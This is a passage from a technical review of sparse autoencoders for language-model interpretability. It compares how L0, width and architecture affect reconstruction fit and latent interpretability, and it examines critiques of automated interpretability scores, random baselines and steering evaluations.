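With an L0 of 18 in the same experiment, some latents mixed concepts, but many were still correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe these mixtures as degenerate solutions. They may arise because, when an SAE can use more latents than there are concepts present, many different dictionaries reconstruct the data about equally well, so reconstruction error no longer distinguishes the correct one. PCA is an extreme example, since it reconstructs perfectly with directions that need not match any concept.

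An SAE can also recover more easily from training with too high an L0 than from training with too low an L0. When L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11, the SAE learned the correct concepts. When L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. Too low an L0 rewards mixed latents, which further training then has trouble removing. If real SAEs behave the same way, starting with too many active latents is safer than starting with too few.

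### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows how many concepts are present in a real activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed an indirect sign of mixing. They use the average similarity between the latents' directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{average of } |\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)| \text{ over all pairs of latents}$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. If many latents absorb a bit of the same common concept, their directions become more alike. Two latents that would otherwise be at right angles, and that each have a component of 0.3 along a third concept, have a cosine of 0.09. In the experiment with 50 concepts, this average was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

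The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average similarity rose sharply as they lowered L0 below about 200. Performance on more than 100 labelled classification tasks also peaked at around 200. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate that the correct L0 is between 200 and 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

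Karvonen and colleagues studied the same layer of the same model and recommended an L0 of 50 to 150. The main difference is that their recommendation takes account of the automated interpretability score, which tends to favour low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test whether anyone could describe the latents, and some of their classification tests used 16 latents together. An autoencoder can do well on such a test by spreading a concept over several latents, even if no single latent represents it clearly.

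The similarity measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the exact optimum. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the measure is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it alongside other tests. They also assume throughout that each concept is a single direction.

A single L0 may also not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, most latents' directions seemed less mixed than at 200, but others showed signs of more mixing. The researchers suspect that 750 is too low for some latents and too high for others. These SAEs used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that picks the most active latents across a whole batch of inputs and so applies much the same cutoff to all of them. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, did much better on the classification tasks at high L0. Some of the harm from a high L0 may therefore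 come from using one cutoff for every latent.

### Different optima for different measures

How interpretability changes with L0 depends on what counts as interpretable. If interpretability means that a reader can say when a latent fires, fewer active latents are usually better, and the strong form of the tradeoff holds over much of the range tested. The main sign of an optimum comes from the two recommendation models where the count peaked at 8. None of the studies asked people to judge latents from SAEs that differed only in L0, so these results come from language models and token patterns.

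If interpretability means that each latent stands for one real concept, there is an optimal number of active latents. In toy data, it equals the average number of concepts present per input, and in the middle of Gemma-2-2B it seems to be around 200. Allowing more active latents improves both fit and interpretability up to that number, but beyond it, any gain in fit comes with more mixing of concepts within latents.

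In that layer, raising L0 from about 50 to 200 improves interpretability in one sense and worsens it in the other. Both sets of results could be right. A latent whose direction is mostly X with a little Y may still fire mainly when X is present. The label "X" would then describe when the latent fires more accurately than what it adds to the reconstruction, and steering the model with the latent would also push it towards Y.

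The best L0 also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 concepts, its latents were least mixed at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts present in an input. A wider SAE can represent more of the concepts in each input, so it needs more active latents. Karvonen and colleagues compared widths over the same range of L0, from 40 to 200, so their widest SAEs may have been furthest below the best L0. Since absorption decreases as L0 rises, this could partly explain why they found more absorption in wider SAEs.

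## At equal width and sparsity, do better-fitting architectures have less interpretable latents?

Adding latents makes them more specific, and raising L0 makes them fire more often, so neither change isolates the effect of better fit. A cleaner test keeps width and L0 the same and changes the architecture, much as Chang and colleagues compared LDA with the correlated topic model at the same K. In such comparisons using human raters, the latents of better-fitting SAEs seemed about as interpretable as those of the others. Some tests without human raters do show that better-fitting SAEs have less interpretable latents, mainly among architectures that already fit well.

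### What changes between architectures

The L1 penalty in a basic ReLU SAE makes latent activities too low. Using an offset to stop latents from firing on overlapping concepts lowers them further. For example, suppose the encoder computes 2 for a latent when its concept is present, and 0.5 when an overlapping concept is present instead. With no offset, the latent wrongly fires in the second case. An offset of −0.5 prevents this but also lowers the correct value from 2 to 1.5.

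Newer architectures avoid these problems in different ways:

- A Gated SAE determines which latents are active in one step and how active they are in another. The L1 penalty applies only to the first step.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, a threshold of 1 gives the correct values, 0 and 2. Its loss penalises the number of active latents directly, and training uses an approximate gradient to adjust the thresholds.
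- TopK SAEs fix the number of active latents for each input, while BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average, so some inputs can use more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces BatchTopK's ranking of latents across a batch.

### Blind ratings of Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) compared Gated and ReLU SAEs on the language models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens; the outputs of MLP layers, which process each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both kinds of layer add their outputs.

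Gated SAEs fitted better at nearly every site. In layer 12 of Pythia's residual stream, for example, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 52 raised the language model's loss from 1.97 to 2.29. A Gated SAE with an L0 of 53 raised it only to 2.13, although it had a third fewer latents.

Five people rated 150 latents from the Pythia SAEs, and seven rated 192 from the Gemma SAEs, with half of the latents from each architecture. They saw the latents in random order and did not know which architecture or layer each came from. They judged whether there was an explanation for when each latent fired, especially for its strongest activations, and answered "Yes" (2 points), "Maybe" (1) or "No" (0).

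| Site | Average rating, Gated minus ReLU | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 |
| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable to ReLU latents but could not say that they were better (p = 0.06). A tradeoff would make Gated latents worse, and the overall interval almost rules that out. The result for the residual stream is less clear, because its interval includes a drop of up to 0.28 points. The gain on MLP outputs is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), even allowing for the three separate tests.

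The comparison is not quite at equal width and sparsity. Each pair of latents came from the same language model, layer and site and had the same rater, but the SAEs could differ in L0. The ReLU SAEs were also 50 percent wider, to make up for the extra compute that Gated SAEs need in training. Since automated scores tend to rise with width, the extra width probably didn't hurt the ReLU ratings.

### Ratings at the same width and similar L0

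A second study, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), matched the SAEs more closely. It compared Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents. The 81 SAEs covered three layers and three kinds of site, and were chosen to have an L0 close to 20, 75 or 150. Five people each rated one latent from every SAE without knowing its architecture, giving 405 ratings. They saw examples from the full range of activation strengths and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the latent was mostly monosemantic.

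At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs fitted consistently better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Interpretability ratings were similar for all three. This comparison is the closest SAE counterpart to comparing topic models at the same K, and it shows no sign that the better-fitting architecture had less interpretable latents.

The study could still have missed a modest decline in interpretability, because it had only 135 ratings per architecture. If people answered "Yes" for about 60 percent of latents, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two architectures would be about 12 percentage points.

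Rajamanoharan and colleagues also used the language model Gemini Flash to describe 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and to predict their activity from the descriptions. The average correlation between predicted and real activity was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs. But Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, so the test did not show whether the descriptions held for new texts. The averages also combined SAEs with very different L0.

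### Latents that fire very often

The random samples in the JumpReLU study almost certainly included none of the latents most likely to reveal a tradeoff, which are those that fire on over 10 percent of tokens. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more of these latents than Gated SAEs did, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these latents tended to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06 percent of the latents in any SAE, so the expected number among the 135 rated latents is below 0.1.

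They could still matter in practice. An SAE near that limit would have almost 80 such latents, which together would make up at least eight of the latents active on an average token, or more than a tenth of them if its L0 were 75.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that changing the loss could reduce the number of these latents in JumpReLU SAEs, but say this might lower fit towards that of Gated SAEs. If so, JumpReLU's better fit depends partly on latents that people find hard to understand. The researchers did not test this, so the tradeoff is only a possibility.

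### Better detection can improve both

Gao and colleagues compared TopK and ReLU SAEs of the same width and similar L0 on GPT-2, using token patterns to explain the latents. The patterns' recall for TopK was more than 1.5 times that for ReLU, and their precision was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times. If a ReLU SAE had a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.3, a TopK SAE at those ratios would have 0.54 and 0.45. The F1 score, which combines the two, would rise from 0.40 to 0.49.

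Gao and colleagues take the result as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. Since TopK also reconstructs better, fit and interpretability improve together in this case. When an encoder stops a latent from firing on accidental matches, a more useful latent can fire in its place, and it becomes easier to describe when the first one fires.

An experiment with Gated SAEs also suggests that much of the gain in fit can come from the encoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with an optimisation algorithm that searched for better codes. The best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ReLU dictionary, though the latter came from an SAE with a much higher L0. There is less reason to expect an improvement in the encoder alone to make latents mix concepts.

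But better encoders don't always make latents easier to interpret. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which picks one latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and repeats this on what remains. *Tree SAE* (2026) compared this method with TopK, Matryoshka and its own architecture, which arranges latents in a hierarchy. Matching pursuit reconstructed activations best but had the lowest automated interpretability scores, which fell further as L0 rose.

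One possible reason is that each choice depends on the latents already chosen. A latent might fire on a text because of what an earlier latent left unexplained, which would be hard to describe. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also discuss an argument for simple encoders, which they trace to Bricken and colleagues. The argument is that a language model is unlikely to use features that only a step-by-step search can detect, so an SAE that needs such a search may find features the model doesn't use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider this an open question.

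### How Matryoshka SAEs protect general latents

Matryoshka SAEs sacrifice some fit to keep general latents intact. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and choose a set of sizes, $\mathcal{M}$, the largest of which is the full width. For every size $m$ in the set, the first $m$ latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\|\mathbf{x} - \left(W_D^{(1:m)}\,\mathbf{h}_{1:m} + \mathbf{b}_D\right)\right\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

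Here $\mathbf{h}_{1:m}$ contains the activities of the first $m$ latents, and $W_D^{(1:m)}$ contains their directions. The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, is an extra loss that helps prevent dead latents.

To see how this discourages feature absorption, suppose again that a general concept appears in 25 percent of inputs and a specific concept appears in 5 percent, always with the general one. The SAE has two latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ contains 1 and 2. The table omits the extra term.

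| Dictionary | Error with the first latent alone | Error with both latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean latent per concept | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Specific latent absorbs the general concept | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

With clean latents, the first latent alone misses only the specific concept, so the error is 1 on 5 percent of inputs. With absorption, the first latent doesn't fire on those inputs, so it misses both concepts and the error is 2. An ordinary SAE's reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so only the nested loss favours the clean dictionary on fit.

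The first latent alone is also a very narrow dictionary, which encourages feature hedging. Mixing the specific concept into its direction, at one ninth the weight of the general concept, lowers the total loss in this example from 0.050 to 0.044. The nested loss therefore discourages absorption but can favor a small amount of mixing.

Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on synthetic concepts arranged in a tree. The ordinary SAE showed absorption, meaning that general latents failed to fire when more specific ones did. The Matryoshka SAE's general latents kept firing in these cases, and its latent directions matched the true concepts with only small overlaps.

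Absorption lets an SAE use one fewer active latent, so preventing it leaves fewer active latents to represent everything else at the same L0. This is one reason to expect a Matryoshka SAE to fit worse than a BatchTopK SAE of the same width.

### Seven architectures in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues found this difference in fit among SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK fitted best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. (P-annealing gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active latents.) At an L0 between 100 and 500, the differences were much smaller, except that P-annealing and ReLU still fitted worse than the others.

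Especially at an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics: feature absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Chanin advises against using the last two, and sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range, so absorption and RAVEL are the strongest evidence. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead.

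Matryoshka SAEs fit worse than BatchTopK SAEs, but their latents cover general concepts more reliably and allow more precise edits, as the strong form of the tradeoff predicts. Similarly, P-annealing SAEs fit worse than Gated SAEs but have less absorption. ReLU SAEs are an exception, with the worst fit and also the worst results on absorption and RAVEL.

Automated interpretability scores do not clearly distinguish the architectures. Matryoshka SAEs lead on other metrics but not on this one, and Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers using such scores have struggled to find statistically significant differences between architectures. They cite a comparison by Anthropic in which most newer architectures scored about the same as one another and better than ReLU. If better fit reduces interpretability slightly, the reduction could also be smaller than the smallest reliable difference in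 the SAEBench score, about 0.016.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs may also be narrower than the number of metrics suggests:

- *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that Matryoshka SAEs did not stand out in tests on models of board games, where researchers know the true concepts.
- On the smaller Pythia-160M, Karvonen and colleagues did not find the advantage in spurious correlation removal.
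- *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same useful features in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

### Can newer training methods avoid the cost?

In the comparison that included matching pursuit, the hierarchical SAE from *Tree SAE* reconstructed activations substantially better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Its automated interpretability scores matched those of Matryoshka SAEs, while TopK scored slightly lower at an L0 of 80. An SAE can therefore fit better than Matryoshka SAEs and still match their automated interpretability. However, these scores are weak evidence about absorption, so the better fit could have drawbacks they don't capture.

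Another method trains one SAE to reconstruct well at many levels of sparsity. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) sums the reconstruction errors from using only the most active latent, the two most active, and so on up to 128. It reports better interpretability than standard training and suggests this may be because more latents fire strongly. Gao and colleagues had tried a simpler version that combined two values of $k$. Their version worked over a wider range of L0 but fit slightly worse than ordinary TopK at the original $k$.

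### Transcoders

A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a component's output from that component's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. A transcoder's latents describe what an MLP layer does with its input, while an SAE's latents describe the result. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained both on the same language models and data. They scored the latents' interpretability with fuzzing, detection and a test that predicts the strength of each activation, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. They measured fit by how much the language model's loss rose when it used each method's output.

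Transcoder latents were significantly more interpretable than SAE latents. On Pythia-160M, ordinary transcoders raised the language model's loss more than SAEs did, so the worse-fitting architecture was more interpretable. Paulo and colleagues then added a direct linear path from the component's input to its output. The resulting skip transcoders fitted better than SAEs and still had higher interpretability scores.

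Skip transcoders are a limited counterexample to the claim that better-fitting architectures always have less interpretable latents. Their linear path improves the fit without going through any latent, so the interpretability score doesn't cover it. Explaining every latent would still leave that part of the output unexplained. Transcoders and SAEs also encode different vectors, and the input that a transcoder encodes may be easier to interpret than the output that an SAE encodes. The result is useful to a researcher choosing between the two methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fit on interpretability.

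### When better fit has a cost

These comparisons support the weak form of the tradeoff. BatchTopK reconstructs better than Matryoshka, and matching pursuit reconstructs better than every architecture it was tested against, but tests of the latents don't produce the same rankings.

At equal width and sparsity, the better-fitting architecture has less interpretable latents in some pairs but not others, and the difference may depend on how far the worse-fitting one is from the lowest possible error. A ReLU SAE with too many accidental activations is not close to that minimum, so removing them can improve fit without making the latents less interpretable. Once an architecture has removed the errors that are easy to fix, more of the remaining gains may come from absorption or from latents that fire very often. This explanation is consistent with Mencattini and colleagues' theory, which predicts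 a loss of interpretability only near the minimum error.

Human raters found no clear loss of interpretability in the earlier improvements, from ReLU to Gated and from Gated to JumpReLU. The signs that better-fitting architectures are less interpretable come instead from language-model judges and tests of labelled concepts. A blind human comparison of BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs, with extra ratings for latents that fire often, would test the strong form of the tradeoff where it seems most likely to hold.

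## Do high interpretability scores show that the latents are the right ones?

An SAE's latents can be easy to describe without corresponding to anything the language model represents. The comparisons of width, L0 and architecture mostly measured fit and intelligibility rather than this correspondence. A latent is intelligible if a person, or a language model standing in for one, can tell when it fires.

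Chang and colleagues compared only fit and intelligibility. A topic model doesn't describe a network, so there are no network units for its topics to match. Topics that make sense may be enough for someone browsing old newspapers, but someone using an SAE to check whether a language model represents deception also needs the latents to correspond to the model.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). They found that researchers need different tests for whether an SAE recovers a known structure, whether people can describe its latents, whether the network uses those latents, and whether they help with a task. Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another.

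### Recovering known features

Researchers can directly measure whether latents match the true features only if they know those features, so Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, to match the data. For each true feature, they looked for the latent with the most similar direction.

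When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three architectures explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents on every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

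In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 inputs and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four architectures had an explained variance of about 0.71, so that measure alone would not have shown that TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent.

The SAEs mostly found the most common features. If the 7 to 9 percent of features that were recovered were exactly the most common ones, they would account for 50 to 59 percent of all feature occurrences, and the 43 percent that TopK recovered would account for almost 99 percent. An SAE can therefore miss most features and still describe much of a typical input. The missing features matter more when the goal is to find a rare concept, as it often is in safety monitoring.

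These results also complicate Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that L0 has a correct value. Their SAE learned all 50 concepts when L0 was correct, but here three architectures failed with the correct L0 and width. One difference is that this test has 32 features per dimension, while earlier synthetic tests typically had about two.

TopK isn't always reliable either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent of 128 features with 20 active latents but only 23.4 percent with 50. More active latents normally improve fit, so fit probably improved there while recovery got worse.

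Korznikov and colleagues first used features that were independent of one another, unlike real concepts, so they repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. Similarity in the table is the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent, averaged over the features.

| Architecture | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
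|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

In this table, better fit mostly goes with a closer match to the true features. At an L0 of 20, the four architectures rank in the same order on both measures, and raising L0 to 100 improves both for all four. If an interpretable latent is one that matches a true feature, this is evidence against the strong form of the tradeoff. The table still supports the weak form, because JumpReLU at an L0 of 100 fits almost as well as TopK at an L0 of 20 but matches the true features much less closely.

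### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs score when they cannot learn freely. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- A Frozen Decoder SAE keeps its latents' directions at random values and learns only when each latent should fire.
- A Frozen Encoder SAE keeps random encoder weights, which largely determine the texts each latent responds to. It learns the firing threshold and the directions.
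- A Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE learns its encoder freely, but every direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value.

If the usual scores reflect what an SAE has learned, the fully trained SAEs should do much better than all three.

A fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder version scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). The test used equal numbers of active and inactive texts, so always answering "no" would score 0.5. The next table gives other results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs. The probing column shows how accurately the best single latent identifies a labelled concept.

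| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | RAVEL (editing one fact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure. The Soft-Frozen Decoder does well on automated interpretability and RAVEL, while the Frozen Decoder comes closest on probing.

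A RAVEL score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder's 0.554 is therefore poor. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained SAE scores only 0.51, so the baselines' similar scores there provide little information.

### How random are the random baselines?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE can learn more than its name suggests. Each of its directions can be as far from the starting value as

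$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to it, both of length one. This allows a turn of about 37 degrees. If $\mathbf{u}$ points along a concept, the latent's cosine similarity to that concept is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

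Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given concept, and they attribute the good scores to "vanishingly small adjustments". The calculation shows that these latents are very unlikely to align closely with a concept, but it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, which is far above chance.

Under a stricter limit, which requires a similarity of at least 0.95 to the starting direction, the learned part of each direction can contribute at most 0.31 instead of 0.6. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the RAVEL editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Probing and editing scores therefore depend only weakly on the learned part, which supports the paper's main criticism of these measures.

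The encoder explains much of the high automated interpretability score, as Chanin's tests with a shuffled decoder and a random encoder suggested. The Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE learns its encoder freely. In the Frozen Encoder version, which does not, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Both studies therefore indicate that a high average score requires a trained encoder but not accurate directions.

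The restricted SAEs also fit less well. The Soft-Frozen Decoder leaves 21.5 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8 percent for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between trained and restricted SAEs, covering two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAEs had significantly better explained variance in all 30, better probing in 21 and better RAVEL scores in 20.

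In these comparisons, fit is the most reliable sign that an SAE has learned something. The automated interpretability score is much less sensitive. Chanin's smallest reliable difference, 0.016, applies to tests of 1,000 latents. If most of the noise comes from which latents the test samples, the threshold for the 200 latents used here would be about 0.036, which is more than the difference between the trained SAE and the Soft-Frozen Decoder version. Two architectures could therefore have similar scores even if their latents represent considerably different things.

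### SAEs on untrained networks

A different test makes the language model random instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several variants:

- the same model before any training;
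- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, layer by layer;
- a similar model that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start;
- a control in which every token receives a new random vector each time it appears.

Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs with 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, 32 of them active at a time. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them mainly by fuzzing, which tests a latent's description on highlighted tokens.

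For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions also had reconstruction scores similar to the trained model's. The difference in interpretability between trained and random versions was larger for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer networks.

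A random network can still preserve structure from its input. Suppose a token's vector is a sparse combination of directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros. If a random layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, the result is

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions are different, but the sparse code $\mathbf{z}$ is the same, so an SAE could recover it from either vector. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with ReLU also preserved sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. In the control, a token has no consistent vector, so an SAE has no connection between words and activations to find.

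Many latents from the random networks respond to a single token. One fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and another on the word "small". A person could see these patterns at once, but they were in the text before the network processed it. In the trained model, by contrast, one latent responds to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

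To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activity in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one that splits its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of log(8), or about 2.1.

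In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those latents represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, entropy was usually lower and did not show the same rise. In the largest random models, latents with high entropy tended to have low interpretability scores, while the trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high scores. A latent that fits one description despite having many different triggers is better evidence of something learned than a high average score.

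The latents from the random networks are not necessarily wrong. A random network does represent which token it has received, so a latent for "small" can correspond to something in it. But that correspondence is not evidence of any computation the network has learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They cite work on chess models in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, so tests with known concepts can detect the difference.

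Later work has built on these criticisms. Chanin describes his audit as complementary to the frozen baselines, and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that random SAE parts and random language models test different explanations for a high score. Neither work treats the results as proof that trained SAEs have learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues also call their work a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

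### Is the automated score wrong, or the theory?

The automated interpretability score tends to be higher for sparser and wider SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues take this to mean that these SAEs are more interpretable. Mencattini and colleagues' theory predicts that tighter limits on L0 and error favour latents that mix concepts. The score moves in the opposite direction, which they interpret as a failure of the score.

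They took SAEs and scores from SAEBench and compared pairs in which one SAE had both a lower L0 and a lower error than the other (or was equal on one). Under their criterion, the sparser, more accurate SAE must have more mixed latents, but the automated score rated it as more interpretable in 89 percent of the TopK pairs and 99 percent of the ReLU pairs. A score unrelated to their theory would disagree with it on about half of the pairs.

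However, the theorem doesn't justify this criterion for arbitrary pairs of SAEs. Let $P_{\min}(R, D)$ be the lowest polysemanticity that any SAE in a fixed class can reach with an L0 of at most $R$ and an error of at most $D$. For two SAEs, $i$ and $j$, the theorem implies

$$P_{\min}(R_i, D_i) \geq P_{\min}(R_j, D_j) \quad \text{if } R_i \leq R_j \text{ and } D_i \leq D_j$$

This compares the purest SAEs possible under each pair of limits, but the criterion compares the SAEs researchers actually trained and requires $P_i \geq P_j$ for those. SAE $j$ could easily be less pure than the purest SAE its looser limits allow, because it wasn't trained for purity. It might be worse than SAE $i$ on all three counts.

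The choice of pairs makes this problem more likely. At a fixed width, an SAE with a higher L0 normally has a lower error, so two well-trained SAEs of the same width and architecture should almost never form a qualifying pair. So most pairs must combine different widths or include an SAE that is far from optimal. Mencattini and colleagues don't state which widths they used, but SAEBench contains SAEs of three widths.

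Different widths easily produce such pairs. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives an error of 0.45 for an SAE with 65,536 latents and 32 active, and 0.55 for one with 4,096 latents and 64 active. The wider SAE is both sparser and more accurate, so under the criterion it must have more mixed latents. But the theorem holds only within a fixed class, and a narrow SAE may have to mix concepts because it has too few latents. If so, a higher automated score for the wider SAE would be correct.

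Mencattini and colleagues used a second test, which adds each SAE's rank on L0 to its rank on error and checks whether polysemanticity falls as the total rises. The automated score moved the wrong way here too, with a correlation of −0.68 for TopK. But at a fixed width, L0 and error mostly move in opposite directions, so their ranks largely cancel. The total therefore again mainly reflects differences between widths or between well and poorly trained SAEs.

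The other scores give more reason to doubt the criterion. Probing violated it on 35 percent of the TopK pairs but on 71 percent of the ReLU pairs. A measure of polysemanticity should not change so much with the architecture, so either probing is also a poor measure or the result depends heavily on which SAEs are compared. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the criterion would not prove that a score measures polysemanticity, and they present the audit as evidence of a mismatch rather than a measurement of interpretability.

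The SAEBench reading could still be wrong. Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores rose with the size of the language model even in random networks. Their SAEs also grew with the models, from about 33,000 latents to 262,000, and they suspect that more specific latents made the test easier. Because the networks differed in size too, SAE width may not be the whole explanation. But the random networks had learned no concepts that could explain the rise, so higher scores for wide SAEs are weaker evidence of better latents.

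The case for lower L0 is stronger, at least for intelligibility, because the results on weak activations and token patterns also support it. The disagreement about width is unresolved. Researchers could test it by asking people to judge the same pairs of SAEs, or by comparing SAEs of one width that all come close to the lowest possible error for their L0.

### Interpretability and steering

Steering tests whether people can use a latent to control the language model. The experimenter adds the latent's direction to the model's activations while the model generates text, which should push the text towards the latent's concept. A language model then rates whether the concept appears, whether the text follows the instruction and whether it reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply.

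*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares this score with automated interpretability for 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, across three language models, five architectures and six levels of L0. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. So in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score steers better about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the scores were unrelated.

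L0 may explain part of this weak relationship. Among SAEs with the same target L0, the average correlation was 0.17, and its interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 but −0.22 at about 520. Each L0 group combined SAEs from three language models, so differences between the models could have raised or lowered the correlations.

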